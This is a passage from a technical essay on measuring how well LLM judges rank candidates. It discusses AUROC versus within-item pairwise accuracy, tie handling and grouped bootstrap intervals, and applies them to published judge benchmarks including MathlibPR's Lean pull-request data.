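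Suppose a judge assesses 50 good and 50 bad changes but returns no score for ten of each. The scored changes form 40 × 40 = 1,600 good-bad pairs, and the judge's AUROC on them is 0.90. All 100 changes would form 2,500 pairs, so the 0.90 leaves out 900 of them. If each missing pair counts as half, as a tie would, the AUROC is (0.90 × 1,600 + 0.5 × 900) / 2,500 = 0.756. It would be 0.576 if the judge ranked all the missing pairs wrongly, and 0.936 if it ranked them all correctly.

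Filling in a number for a missing score has a different effect from counting each of its comparisons as half. A filled-in 0.5 ranks above every change the judge scored at 0.4 and below every change it scored at 0.6. If the judge scores nearly everything above 0.7, a 0.5 ranks the missing cases near the bottom, as if the judge had rejected them. Filling in 0, as OpenAI's scoring tool does with non-numeric replies, has this effect with any judge, and it raises AUROC if the missing scores are mostly for bad changes.

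The safest approach is to retry failed cases under a rule fixed in advance, then report how many are still missing for each label. An evaluator comparing two judges can report one AUROC for the cases both judges scored and another for all cases, counting each pair with a missing score as half. If the two results favour different judges, the comparison depends on how the failures are handled.

### Intervals when candidates share an item

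An AUROC from a sample needs an interval, and the number of pairs exaggerates how much evidence there is. The twenty changes form 91 pairs, but each accepted change appears in seven of them and each rejected change in thirteen. Hanley and McNeil give a standard error that allows for this overlap:

SE = √{[θ(1 − θ) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₊n₋)}

Here θ is the AUROC, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. Q₁ is the probability that two random positive cases both score above one random negative case, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive case scores above two random negative ones. For the 109 CT scans, the standard error is 0.032. Treating the 2,958 pairs as independent would give about 0.005.

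For the twenty code changes, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.14 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The interval includes 0.5, so these data are not enough to tell whether this judge ranks changes better than chance.

The formula still treats the cases themselves as independent. That is reasonable for scans of different patients but not for three versions of one pull request, which share a purpose, most of their code and usually an author. If a judge overrates one version because of a mistake about the purpose, it will probably overrate the other two.

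If a dataset contains ten identical copies of each of the twenty changes, its AUROC is still 0.555, but the formula's standard error falls from 0.14 to 0.04. The standard error should not fall, because the copies add no information.

The remedy is to resample whole items, using a form of the statistical method known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw pull requests at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data.
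2. Include every version of each pull request, as many times as that pull request came up.
3. Compute the AUROC of this sample.
4. Repeat the procedure about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the example with copies, all ten copies of a change enter or leave a sample together, so the interval stays as wide as it was for the original twenty changes.

Treating versions as independent can also make the interval too wide. Suppose a judge scores both the accepted and the rejected version of a pull request too high because of the topic. The accepted version's score raises AUROC and the rejected version's score lowers it, so the two errors partly cancel. Resampling by item keeps the versions together, so the interval also accounts for this cancellation.

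To compare two judges, the evaluator should use the same resampled pull requests for both and compute the difference between their AUROCs for each resample. The interval for that difference is usually narrower than the separate intervals would suggest, because the same easy and hard cases affect both AUROCs. Kim and Kang use paired intervals like this to compare two measures of confidence on the same answers.

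The unit to resample depends on the claim. An evaluator who wants to use data from several projects to predict how a judge will do on new ones should resample projects, because pull requests from the same project share standards and maintainers. With only three or four projects, the resulting interval is unreliable, and resampling can't make up for having so few.

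## Pairwise accuracy within one item

Someone choosing between two versions of a pull request does not need to know how either compares with unrelated changes, but AUROC includes those comparisons too. Within-item pairwise accuracy uses only pairs from the same item. Each pair has a better and a worse candidate and earns

- 1 if the better candidate has the higher score
- 0.5 if the scores tie
- 0 if the worse candidate has the higher score

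The metric is the mean over all these pairs. In the running example, the accepted version 3 scores 0.80, which is higher than version 1 (0.70) and tied with version 2, so the accuracy is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. A judge that scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and so does one that gives every version the same score.

Versions 1 and 2 don't form a pair because both are labeled "not accepted", so the labels don't rank one above the other. A pull request whose versions all have the same label yields no pairs and is excluded, so an evaluator should report how many pull requests remain.

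The evaluator also has to choose between averaging over pairs and averaging over items. Suppose two pull requests each have an accepted version, but the first has nine earlier versions and the second has one. If the judge gets all nine pairs right in the first and the single pair wrong in the second, its accuracy is 90% over pairs but 50% over pull requests. The second average better describes how the judge does on a typical pull request.

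### AUROC as a mixture of two accuracies

AUROC is the mean of the same credits over every pair of a positive and a negative case, wherever they come from. With P positive and N negative cases there are P × N such pairs. An item with pᵢ positive and nᵢ negative candidates supplies pᵢ × nᵢ of them, and all other pairs join two different items. Splitting the mean accordingly gives

AUROC = w × A_same + (1 − w) × A_cross

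w = Σ pᵢnᵢ / (P × N)

Here A_same is the within-item accuracy averaged over pairs, A_cross is the accuracy on pairs from different items, and w is the share of pairs that come from the same item. Usually w is tiny. If each of 100 pull requests has one accepted and one earlier version, only 100 of the 10,000 pairs are same-item pairs. Getting all 100 right instead of all 100 wrong would raise a judge's AUROC by only 0.01.

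The two accuracies can differ greatly. Suppose a judge scores three pull requests like this:

| Pull request | Accepted version | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The accepted version always scores higher than the earlier version of the same pull request, so within-item accuracy is 100%. But the accepted version of C scores below the earlier versions of A and B, and the accepted version of B scores below the earlier version of A. Only three of the six cross-item pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is (3 + 3) / 9 = 0.67. With 100 pull requests spaced in the same way, AUROC would be 0.505, although within-item accuracy would still be 100%.

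The opposite can also happen. Suppose one pull request has nine acceptable versions scored 0.90 and an unacceptable one scored 0.95, while another has one acceptable version scored 0.05 and nine unacceptable ones scored 0.10. All 18 same-item pairs are in the wrong order, so within-item accuracy is 0%. Of the 82 cross-item pairs, 81 are right, because the nine versions at 0.90 all beat the nine at 0.10. AUROC is therefore 81 / 100 = 0.81, which comes entirely from the difference in scores between the two pull requests.

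Adding the same amount to all scores within one item never changes within-item accuracy, but it can change AUROC. In the table above, subtracting each pull request's mean score would leave every accepted version at +0.025 and every earlier one at −0.025, and AUROC would rise from 0.67 to 1. Within-item accuracy therefore does not measure whether a judge's scores are comparable between items.

### Four responses to the same prompt

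The benchmark that Landesberg used shows the same gap in real data. Its 5,000 prompts come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. For each prompt, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote two responses under the same instructions and a third under different instructions. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters wrote the fourth. The responses were therefore often similar in quality, as they are when someone generates several drafts and keeps the best.

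The reference labels were numbers from 0 to 1, so Landesberg measured agreement with the correlations given earlier, 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts, instead of AUROC. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. These figures make it possible to split the overall correlation, much like AUROC. The within-prompt part is

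√(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 ≈ 0.06

The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts got good responses. A judge that could not rank responses to the same prompt could still have reached a correlation of 0.41.

Picking the top-scored response found the best one on 31.6% of prompts, when a random pick among four would find it about 25% of the time. The 21% of the possible improvement mentioned earlier is what Landesberg calls recovery, which takes the size of the differences into account:

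recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best possible pick − random pick)

Each term is the mean label of the responses chosen in that way. The 95% interval for the 21% runs from 18.9% to 23.3%.

The gap between overall and within-prompt correlation should be smaller when less of the variation lies between prompts. Landesberg found this on 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, where only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems. The correlations were 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems, and recovery was 30%. In a pilot closer to ordinary use, one model wrote all four responses to each prompt. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%, a very uncertain figure because the pilot had just 24 prompts.

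Within-prompt measures can also overstate how well a judge chooses if the candidates are too easy to tell apart. The benchmark has a fifth, deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other four. Similarly, testing a judge on pairs of a finished change and an empty one doesn't show whether it can choose between a contributor's last two drafts.

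### The effect of ties

The judge's scores tied in 66.5% of the pairs of similar responses. When they differed and the labels did too, the judge was right 67.6% of the time, which sounds usable but ignores the ties. If t is the share of ties and p is the accuracy on the other pairs, accuracy with ties counted as half is

tie-adjusted accuracy = (1 − t) × p + t / 2

For this judge, that gives 0.335 × 0.676 + 0.3325 = 55.9%. Landesberg describes the adjustment only in words and reports 55.2%. The formula also comes close to two other results in the paper, from a test that compared separate scores with direct comparisons:

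| Test | Ties | Accuracy without ties | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| main benchmark | 66.5% | 67.6% | 55.9% | 55.2% |
| 7,000 pairs, separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.1% | 60.5% |
| 7,000 pairs, direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% | 80.6% |

The remaining differences may come from pairs with tied labels, which made up 16.1% of pairs in the main benchmark. The main figure would fit if Landesberg counted each tied pair as half, and the other two would fit if the study left tied pairs out.

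Landesberg repeated the experiment with five other judges on 500 of the prompts. The tie-adjusted accuracies below come from the formula:

| Judge | Correlation, overall | Correlation, within prompts | Ties | Accuracy without ties | Tie-adjusted accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 70% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 61% | 47.7% |
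| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 60% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 66.4% | 57% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 60.4% | 54% | 18.6% |

Every judge's overall correlation is higher than its within-prompt correlation. Ties also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.2 when its scores differed, but it tied more than twice as often and recovered much less. Tie-adjusted accuracy ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, while accuracy excluding ties does not.

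When a judge picks the best of four responses, a small gain in tie-adjusted accuracy can produce a much larger gain in recovery. Landesberg estimates that a recovery of 25% requires an accuracy of about 54%, a recovery of 50% requires about 60%, and a recovery of 75% requires about 69%. These estimates are rough, since the main judge recovered only 21% with an accuracy of 55.2%.

### Asking for a direct comparison

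Showing the judge both responses and asking which is better can reduce ties. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs with a prompt that allowed "A", "B" or "TIE". Ties fell from 59.8% with separate scoring to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In the 3,662 pairs whose separate scores tied although their labels differed, the direct comparison gave a decision 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. Both methods' recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response.

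The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four responses per prompt. The judge either scored each response separately, which took four calls, or compared every possible pair, which took six. Landesberg also simulated a cheaper version with only four comparisons:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, six comparisons | Recovery, four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
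| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The six comparisons used more than twice as many tokens as the separate scores and still did worse. The samples are small, and Landesberg concludes that the benefit of direct comparison depends on the judge and the task.

A simpler explanation may be that the judge in the main benchmark was GPT-4.1-nano, not GPT-5. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% here from separate scores, but Landesberg also names it as the judge that recovered 21% in the main benchmark. The main benchmark seems to reuse data from *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which has the same number of Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five sources of responses. In that earlier study, GPT-5 supplied the labels and the judge was GPT-4.1-nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much. Landesberg also reports running GPT-5 at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a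 model's output, but the earlier study reports that GPT-5 did not offer this setting at the time.

If the scores in the main benchmark came from GPT-4.1-nano, the 21% measures how well a small model predicts GPT-5's ratings. The test on 7,000 pairs would then have changed the model as well as the question, and part of the jump to 61.2% would come from using a stronger judge that also produced the labels. I think this is likely, but the published descriptions don't settle it. The case for direct comparison depends on which model produced the scores, but the difference between overall and within-prompt correlation does not, since it also appeared with the five other judges.

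### Score differences across prompts and within them

*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) is more optimistic about comparisons, arguing that a judge's scores are poor measurements but useful for deciding which of two responses is better. Sood compared responses by taking the sign of the difference between their separate scores, without asking the judge for new comparisons. On a public set of responses, the scores correlated with the labels at only 0.39, but when two scores were not tied, the sign of their difference matched the labels 73.6% of the time.

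The data are a public sample from Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, so this is not independent evidence. The main analysis uses 480 labelled responses, while the full benchmark has about ten times as many prompts. According to the sample's documentation, GPT-4.1-nano was the judge and GPT-5 provided the labels.

The 73.6% also measures accuracy across prompts rather than within one item. The 480 responses came from one model, with one response per prompt, so all 111,400 pairs in the calculation join different prompts. The figure also excludes ties. With ties counted as half, accuracy was 64.1%, which implies that about 40% of the pairs tied. Most of them tied because the judge gave 61% of the responses a score of exactly 0.85.

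For comparisons within a prompt, Sood had only 49 pairs. The judge was right in 22 of the 26 pairs without a tie, or 84.6%, and its tie-adjusted accuracy was 68.4%. But most of these successes involved the deliberately unhelpful responses:

| Compared with the base model's response | Pairs | Ties | Right without a tie | Tie-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same model, same instructions | 14 | 12 | 0 of 2 | 43% |
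| same model, different instructions | 15 | 9 | 4 of 6 | 57% |
| unhelpful response | 20 | 2 | 18 of 18 | 95% |

Without the unhelpful responses, the judge was right in 4 of 8 untied pairs, and the tie-adjusted accuracy over all 29 pairs was 50%. That is too little data to show whether the judge can compare similar responses. Sood considers the frequent ties useful because they indicate that two responses are close. This helps someone who can send close cases to a person, but not someone who has to pick a response automatically.

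### Ranking eight answers at once

A judge that must rank all the candidates in order cannot give ties. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used this format in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, with multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered each question at least 16 times. The researchers then drew pools of eight attempts, and the same model ranked the written reasoning of each attempt without seeing the chosen answers separately.

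Their measure, rank AUC, is the probability that a correct attempt ranks above a wrong one from the same pool, which is within-item pairwise accuracy with no ties. They computed it over 67,163 pools and 823,988 pairs, giving each pair the same weight. A pool with four correct and four wrong attempts contributes 16 pairs, while a pool with one correct and seven wrong contributes 7, so the measure gives less weight to pools where the right answer is rare.

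Rank AUC depended strongly on how often the model had answered the question correctly. It was below 0.5 for questions with the smallest share of correct attempts, so the judge tended to prefer wrong reasoning to right reasoning on those questions. It rose quickly as that share increased, and the fitted curve was halfway from 0.5 to its maximum when 14.7% of attempts were correct.

The judge might have found it easier to rank pools with more correct attempts. To test this, Ji and colleagues built pools with exactly two correct and six wrong attempts for 12,184 questions. The curve had almost the same shape, with its halfway point at 12.2%. They conclude that questions with few correct attempts also tend to produce right and wrong reasoning that is harder to tell apart. A judge's average accuracy may therefore greatly overstate its accuracy on the hardest items, where choosing well would help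 most.

The average can hide other differences. When another model, Mimo v2.5, wrote the attempts, DeepSeek's mean rank AUC was 0.849 whether or not Mimo had reasoned at length first. But accuracy rose steeply with the share of correct attempts when Mimo had reasoned at length, and barely changed when it had not. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend testing a judge on candidates from the generator it will be used with.

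High within-item accuracy doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked answer is correct. Suppose each item has one correct answer and seven wrong ones. A judge that always ranks the correct answer second places it above six of the seven wrong ones, so its pairwise accuracy is 86%, but its top-ranked answer is always wrong. Another judge could also score 86% by ranking the correct answer first for six out of seven items and last for the seventh, and its top-ranked answer would be right 86% of the time. Someone who will use only the top-ranked answer should also measure how often it is right.

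In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, the judge's top pick was right for 69.0% of 81,390 pools, which included some from a fifth, harder benchmark. The most common answer in the pool was right for 63.8%. Weighting each answer by both the number of attempts that gave it and the ranks of those attempts reached about 70.9%. On questions where more than 62.5% but less than 100% of all attempts were correct, following the judge was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than following the majority.

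### How translation researchers handle grouping and ties

Machine translation researchers have dealt with the same questions for over a decade. At the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), they test automatic metrics by having them score several systems' translations of the same sentences and comparing the scores with human ratings. Here, each source sentence is an item and its translations are the candidates.

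*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes three ways to group translations: all together, by source sentence, or by the system that produced them. WMT mostly grouped by source sentence, but pooled all translations in 2021 and reported all three groupings in 2022. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) still lists all three as the main options.

One argument against pooling comes from metrics that use only the source sentence and never the translation. Such a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it can gain credit only for separating sentences that are hard to translate from easier ones. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) includes results for one of these metrics, which came 25th on three of the paper's measures but 13th on the fourth, ahead of metrics that use the translation. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in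 NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) reports that earlier work with such metrics found that both pooling and grouping by system can be unfair. Grouping by sentence removes the advantage gained from differences in sentence difficulty.

There is less agreement on ties. WMT's measure was a version of Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, and its treatment of ties changed several times. Converting τ to an accuracy with (1 + τ) / 2 shows how much the choice matters. The last column applies each rule to the main judge in Landesberg's benchmark, with 66.5% ties and 67.6% accuracy on the rest:

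| When the metric's scores tie | Years at WMT | Accuracy of Landesberg's judge |
|---|---|---|
| count the pair as wrong | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | 22.6% |
| leave the pair out | 2013 | 67.6% |
| count the pair as half | 2014–2016 | 55.9% |

Counting ties as wrong lets a judge improve its result without judging any better. Deutsch and colleagues found that breaking ties at random could raise the τ of a GPT-3.5-based metric from −0.34 to about 0.15. Leaving ties out lets a judge raise its accuracy by giving equal scores to difficult pairs. Counting each tie as half correct avoids both problems because it equals the average result of breaking ties at random.

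WMT's choice for 2021 and 2022, a version called τ_b, is undefined when all the scores for a sentence are equal, and in practice such sentences dropped out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues showed that rounding a metric's scores to a few levels could greatly improve its result by causing more sentences to drop out. MaTESe, a metric with many ties, got 0.281 on its remaining 773 sentences, while Metric-X got 0.270 on 1,133. On those same 773 sentences, Metric-X got 0.296. An evaluator comparing two judges should therefore keep the items where one judge gives every candidate the same score.

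Deutsch and colleagues propose a different accuracy measure, which gives full credit for a tie when the human ratings also tie and none when the human ratings differ. This suits translation, where tied human ratings often mean that both translations are free of errors. In their English–German data, 53% of pairs had tied ratings, so a metric that gives every translation the same score gets an accuracy of about 53%. Very fine-grained scores almost never tie exactly, so the method also finds a threshold below which a difference in scores counts as a tie. The best threshold did not always carry over from one year's data to the next.

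Their rule fits accept-or-reject labels less well. Two rejected versions of a pull request have the same label, but one may be much better than the other, so a judge that scores them differently hasn't made a mistake. For such labels, it makes more sense to leave out pairs with the same label and count tied scores as half correct. Practice varies even within translation research. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) uses τ_b averaged over source sentences for one test and counts ties as wrong in another.

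### When pooled AUROC is the right measure

A maintainer deciding which of 300 unrelated pull requests to review first needs comparisons between items. Recognising that some kinds of change usually get accepted helps a judge with this task, even if it doesn't help the judge choose between two versions of the same change. The judge with an AUROC of 0.81 and a within-item accuracy of 0% would be good at this task, while the judge with a within-item accuracy of 100% would order unrelated pull requests no better than chance.

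To evaluate scores for a queue of pull requests, the evaluator should take one version of each, preferably the one current when a maintainer would have looked at it. Every pair then contains two different items, so AUROC equals the cross-item accuracy. Including every version would add comparisons that never occur in the queue and give more weight to pull requests with many versions.

When the goal is to find out which of two coding agents writes better changes on average, errors on individual items can cancel out. Landesberg and Narayan found that averaging GPT-4.1-nano's raw scores over many prompts put pairs of systems in the right order 90.9% of the time. In Sood's small sample, the same judge's scores were of little use for choosing between similar responses to one prompt. Averaging does not remove a bias that favours one system, such as a preference for longer answers, so a good result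 on either ranking metric is not enough to show that a comparison of systems is fair.

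## Both ranking metrics on one benchmark: acceptance of Mathlib contributions

MathlibPR, the source of the running example, reports AUROC and within-item pairwise accuracy for the same judges' scores. Its results show that AUROC, which is pooled across items, depends little on within-item accuracy, and that the way a benchmark is built can move both metrics away from 50%.

Mathlib is written in Lean, which checks every proof, so a contribution that compiles is mathematically correct. It may still duplicate an existing result or be in the wrong file. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) explains that a piece of mathematics can usually be set up in several ways, some much easier to build on than others, and that choosing well takes expert knowledge. Anyone may review a contribution, and a group of experienced reviewers can recommend it to the roughly 30 maintainers. Once a maintainer approves it, a bot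 merges it.

### Where the versions and labels come from

Xie and colleagues started from the 33,444 pull requests that Mathlib had closed by April 5, 2026. Of these, 24,172 changed Lean files, and 12,063 ended up in the benchmark. The benchmark includes the accepted version of each merged pull request. It also includes the first version that built if the author later revised that version and the records of past build checks allow it. For unmerged pull requests, it includes the first version that built, the last version before closure, or both.

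| Source | Label | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| merged pull request, final version | accepted | 11,409 |
| merged pull request, earlier version | not accepted | 3,687 |
| pull request never merged | not accepted | 799 |

All 15,895 versions build, so a judge can't succeed by spotting code that fails to compile. The acceptance rate of 71.8% comes from how the data were collected, since 7,722 of the merged pull requests supply only an accepted version, so it doesn't estimate the chance that maintainers will accept the next version in their queue.

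The label "not accepted" is also weaker than "rejected", because an author may have kept working after the first successful build even though no reviewer objected to that version.

Judges see each version at three stages:

- **Stage 1:** the diff (the lines added and removed), the changed files, the files they import, and short digests of Mathlib's rules on naming, style and documentation.
- **Stage 2:** the same, plus automatic diagnostics on matters such as style errors, imports and missing documentation.
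- **Stage 3:** the same, plus the title and description of the pull request.

The benchmark withholds reviewers' comments and discussion at every stage, because these would often give away the outcome.

Four of the judges receive only the prompt. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3-8B are general reasoning models, while Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B were trained to write Lean proofs. The other two are coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They can also search a read-only copy of the library, which should help them detect duplicated results. The agents judged only the balanced subset of 500 accepted and 500 unaccepted versions. Codex ran with reasoning set to "none", so its results may understate what GPT-5.4 can do.

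### What the judges return

Every judge fills in the same form. The "verdict" field can be merge-ready, not merge-ready or uncertain. The "p_merge_ready" field is the score, which Xie and colleagues interpret on a scale from 0 to 1, and "overall_confidence" is the judge's confidence in its own verdict. The judge then rates eight aspects of the change, such as documentation and fit with the rest of the library, and lists strengths, blockers and required changes.

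AUROC and pairwise accuracy use only "p_merge_ready". The paper and its appendices report no results based on "overall_confidence" and no ECE, Brier score or reliability diagram for either number. MathlibPR therefore provides evidence about how well these judges rank contributions, but not about whether a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of acceptance.

A calibration result would be hard to interpret anyway. The prompt doesn't define the score as a probability or state what share of versions were accepted. It also tells judges to ignore the "eventual merge outcome", which is what the label records. This instruction is presumably meant to stop judges from using anything they remember about the pull request, but a judge could read it as a request to rate quality rather than predict what maintainers did.

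In one published reply, Claude Code gives the verdict "not merge-ready" with a score of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.75. Subtracting the confidence from 1, as is usual for a negative verdict, gives 0.25, which is close to the score. The benchmark discards both numbers, although they are readable, because a syntax error later in the reply makes it invalid.

### Results with the fullest context

The table shows the Stage 3 results. Recall is the share of versions with a given label for which the judge gave the matching verdict, and balanced accuracy is the mean of the two recalls. The values in the "No-skill level" column are calculated as explained below.

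| Judge | Valid output | Recall, accepted | Recall, not accepted | Balanced accuracy | No-skill level | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 92.9% | 69.8% | 2.3% | 36.0% | 35.5% | 0.524 |
| Qwen | 97.0% | 48.3% | 0.0% | 24.1% | 24.2% | 0.484 |
| Goedel | 13.5% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.531 |
| Kimina | 11.3% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 0.516 |
| Codex | 99.9% | 92.0% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 47.9% | 0.613 |
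| Claude Code | 56.2% | 38.0% | 12.0% | 25.0% | 19.5% | 0.662 |

Five of the six judges have a balanced accuracy below 50%. The benchmark counts "uncertain" verdicts and invalid outputs as errors for both labels, so a score below 50% usually doesn't mean that a judge is worse than guessing. Random guessing reaches 50% only if every guess is one of the two firm verdicts.

A judge with no skill gives each verdict equally often for accepted and unaccepted versions. If it rates a share m of the versions "merge-ready" and a share n "not merge-ready", its recalls are m and n, so its balanced accuracy is (m + n) / 2, or half its share of firm verdicts. DeepSeek gave a firm verdict in 71.0% of cases, and its balanced accuracy of 36.0% is almost the same as the 35.5% expected with no skill. It rated about 67% of the unaccepted versions merge-ready, compared with 69.8% of the accepted ones. Claude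 Code gave a firm verdict in only 38.9% of cases, but 64% of those verdicts were right.

The invalid outputs mostly reflect problems with format and time limits, not with code review. Goedel's were essays, and Kimina's were blocks of Lean code. Claude Code either made syntax errors or ran out of time, with 35.8% of its outputs exceeding the 300-second limit. Codex's interface forced its replies into the required format, while Claude Code's prompt only described it. The prompt-only models could get two chances to repair a malformed reply, but the agents got none.

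Claude Code has the higher AUROC, but because of these failures that figure covers only 562 of the 1,000 versions. The published verdict shares and recalls imply that those versions form 27% to 32% of all pairs of an accepted and an unaccepted version. If every other pair counts as half correct, Claude Code's AUROC is about 0.55, below Codex's 0.61. So Codex would be more useful for ordering a whole queue under these conditions, although Claude Code may be the better judge when it finishes.

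Codex can have an AUROC of 0.613 and still miss 88% of the unaccepted versions because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Codex tends to score unaccepted versions a little lower than accepted ones, but still rates most of them merge-ready. A stricter threshold would catch more of them but would also reject many accepted versions. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold at this AUROC could catch about 58% of unaccepted versions while rejecting 42% of accepted ones.

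### The same verdicts at two base rates

Xie and colleagues advise against directly comparing agents with prompt-only models, because the agents judged only the balanced subset. The subset's lower base rate doesn't in itself affect AUROC or the recalls. The missing outputs and small sample are greater problems. With 500 versions per label, the 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.61 is roughly 0.58 to 0.65, so the differences between Codex's AUROCs at the three stages (0.632, 0.589 and 0.613) may be mostly chance, especially as each stage used a slightly different subset.

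The base rate affects how often a verdict is right. On the subset, Codex called 875 versions merge-ready, and maintainers had accepted 460 of them, or 53%. It called 83 versions not merge-ready, and 60 of those verdicts, or 72%, were right. If its recall on accepted and unaccepted versions stayed the same at the full benchmark's base rate, 74% of its merge-ready verdicts would be right, but only 51% of its not-merge-ready verdicts would be.

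| Codex's verdict | Right on the subset | Right at a 71.8% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| merge-ready | 53% | 74% |
| not merge-ready | 72% | 51% |

On the subset, the judge's rejections are more reliable than its acceptances, but at the higher base rate its rejections are correct about half the time. A stated confidence that matched these frequencies in one setting would therefore be miscalibrated in the other.

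### 3,687 pairs out of 51 million

Each merged pull request with an earlier version forms one within-item pair, so there are 3,687 such pairs, and averaging over pairs gives the same result as averaging over pull requests. AUROC on the full benchmark uses many more:

11,409 × 4,486 = 51,180,774 pairs

About one in 13,900 of these pairs comes from the same pull request. If a judge with valid scores for every version went from ordering all 3,687 of those same-request pairs wrongly to ordering them all correctly, its AUROC would rise by only 0.00007. The pooled AUROC is therefore almost no evidence of whether a judge can compare two versions of the same change.

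Xie and colleagues measured that ability separately for the prompt-only models, counting ties as half:

| Judge | Stage | Usable pairs | Pairwise accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1 | 3,563 | 38.0% | 0.405 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 3,467 | 52.5% | 0.514 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 3,101 | 51.1% | 0.524 |
| Qwen | 1 | 3,460 | 50.4% | 0.499 |
| Qwen | 2 | 3,442 | 51.3% | 0.497 |
| Qwen | 3 | 3,479 | 49.1% | 0.484 |
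| Goedel | 1 | 610 | 28.4% | 0.300 |
| Goedel | 2 | 151 | 50.3% | 0.513 |
| Goedel | 3 | 101 | 49.0% | 0.531 |

Kimina's accuracy was close to 50% at every stage, on at most 297 pairs.

### Can the models recognise revision progress?

Xie and colleagues conclude that current models can't reliably tell which version maintainers accepted. Qwen's results, all close to 50%, fit that conclusion, but DeepSeek's and Goedel's Stage 1 results don't. A judge that detected no relevant difference between the versions would get about 50%. With 3,563 pairs, the standard error is at most 0.84 percentage points, so DeepSeek's 38.0% is more than 14 standard errors below chance. Goedel's 28.4% is more than 10 standard errors below. Both models responded to some difference between the versions and systematically favored the earlier version. Reversing DeepSeek's Stage 1 scores would give a pairwise accuracy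 of 62.0% and an AUROC of 0.595, better than its results at any stage.

The models may really have preferred the earlier versions. Revisions often add code and documentation, and a longer change gives a judge more to criticise.

Another possible cause is the way the benchmark builds its diffs. For an unaccepted version, the diff compares the contributor's branch with the point where it split off from Mathlib. For an accepted version, the diff comes from the commit that the bot added to the main branch. Every pair therefore contains one diff of each kind. If the two methods produce diffs that differ in length, format or the files they include, a model could respond to those differences rather than to the quality of the code.

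The AUROC column gives this explanation some support. AUROC doesn't have to match pairwise accuracy here, yet at Stage 1 both metrics are below 50% by similar amounts. Whatever affected DeepSeek's and Goedel's scores seems to separate accepted from unaccepted versions across the whole benchmark. A difference in how the diffs were made would do that, but so would a general tendency to score longer, more polished changes lower. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator could build the diff for the same accepted version both ways and check whether the score changes.

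DeepSeek's improvement at Stage 2 is just as hard to interpret. The diagnostics added at that stage come from Mathlib's historical check records where these exist. For accepted versions without such records, Xie and colleagues ran a style check and labeled the result as local in a header. A model has no obvious way to interpret the header, but the two kinds of report may also differ in content. The rise from 38.0% to 52.5% could come from useful information about the code, from cleaner-looking reports for accepted versions, or from the model relying less on the diff once it has diagnostics.

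A judge with some skill can also have an accuracy near 50% if many of its scores tie, and the paper doesn't report how many do. If 60% of DeepSeek's pairs tied at Stage 2, an accuracy of 52.5% would mean it ranked about 56% of the other pairs correctly. In some pairs, the judge may have had little to compare. The prompt includes at most the first 24,000 characters of the diff and 12,000 characters from the changed files, so it can leave out a late revision to a large change.

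The benchmark has no pairwise results for its strongest judges, the coding agents, because their subsets contain fewer than 15 complete pairs per stage, too few for an estimate. It is therefore still unknown whether coding agents can recognise revision progress. A test on 500 pairs would take only 1,000 runs, the same number as one stage of the existing experiment, and its standard error would be at most 2.2 percentage points.

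### How noisy the labels are

Pull requests closed for reasons unrelated to the code could make good judges look bad. Xie and colleagues checked this by removing all 799 versions that came from unmerged pull requests. AUROC and balanced accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for every judge at every stage. Such closures can't affect the pairwise results, because both versions in a pair come from a merged pull request.

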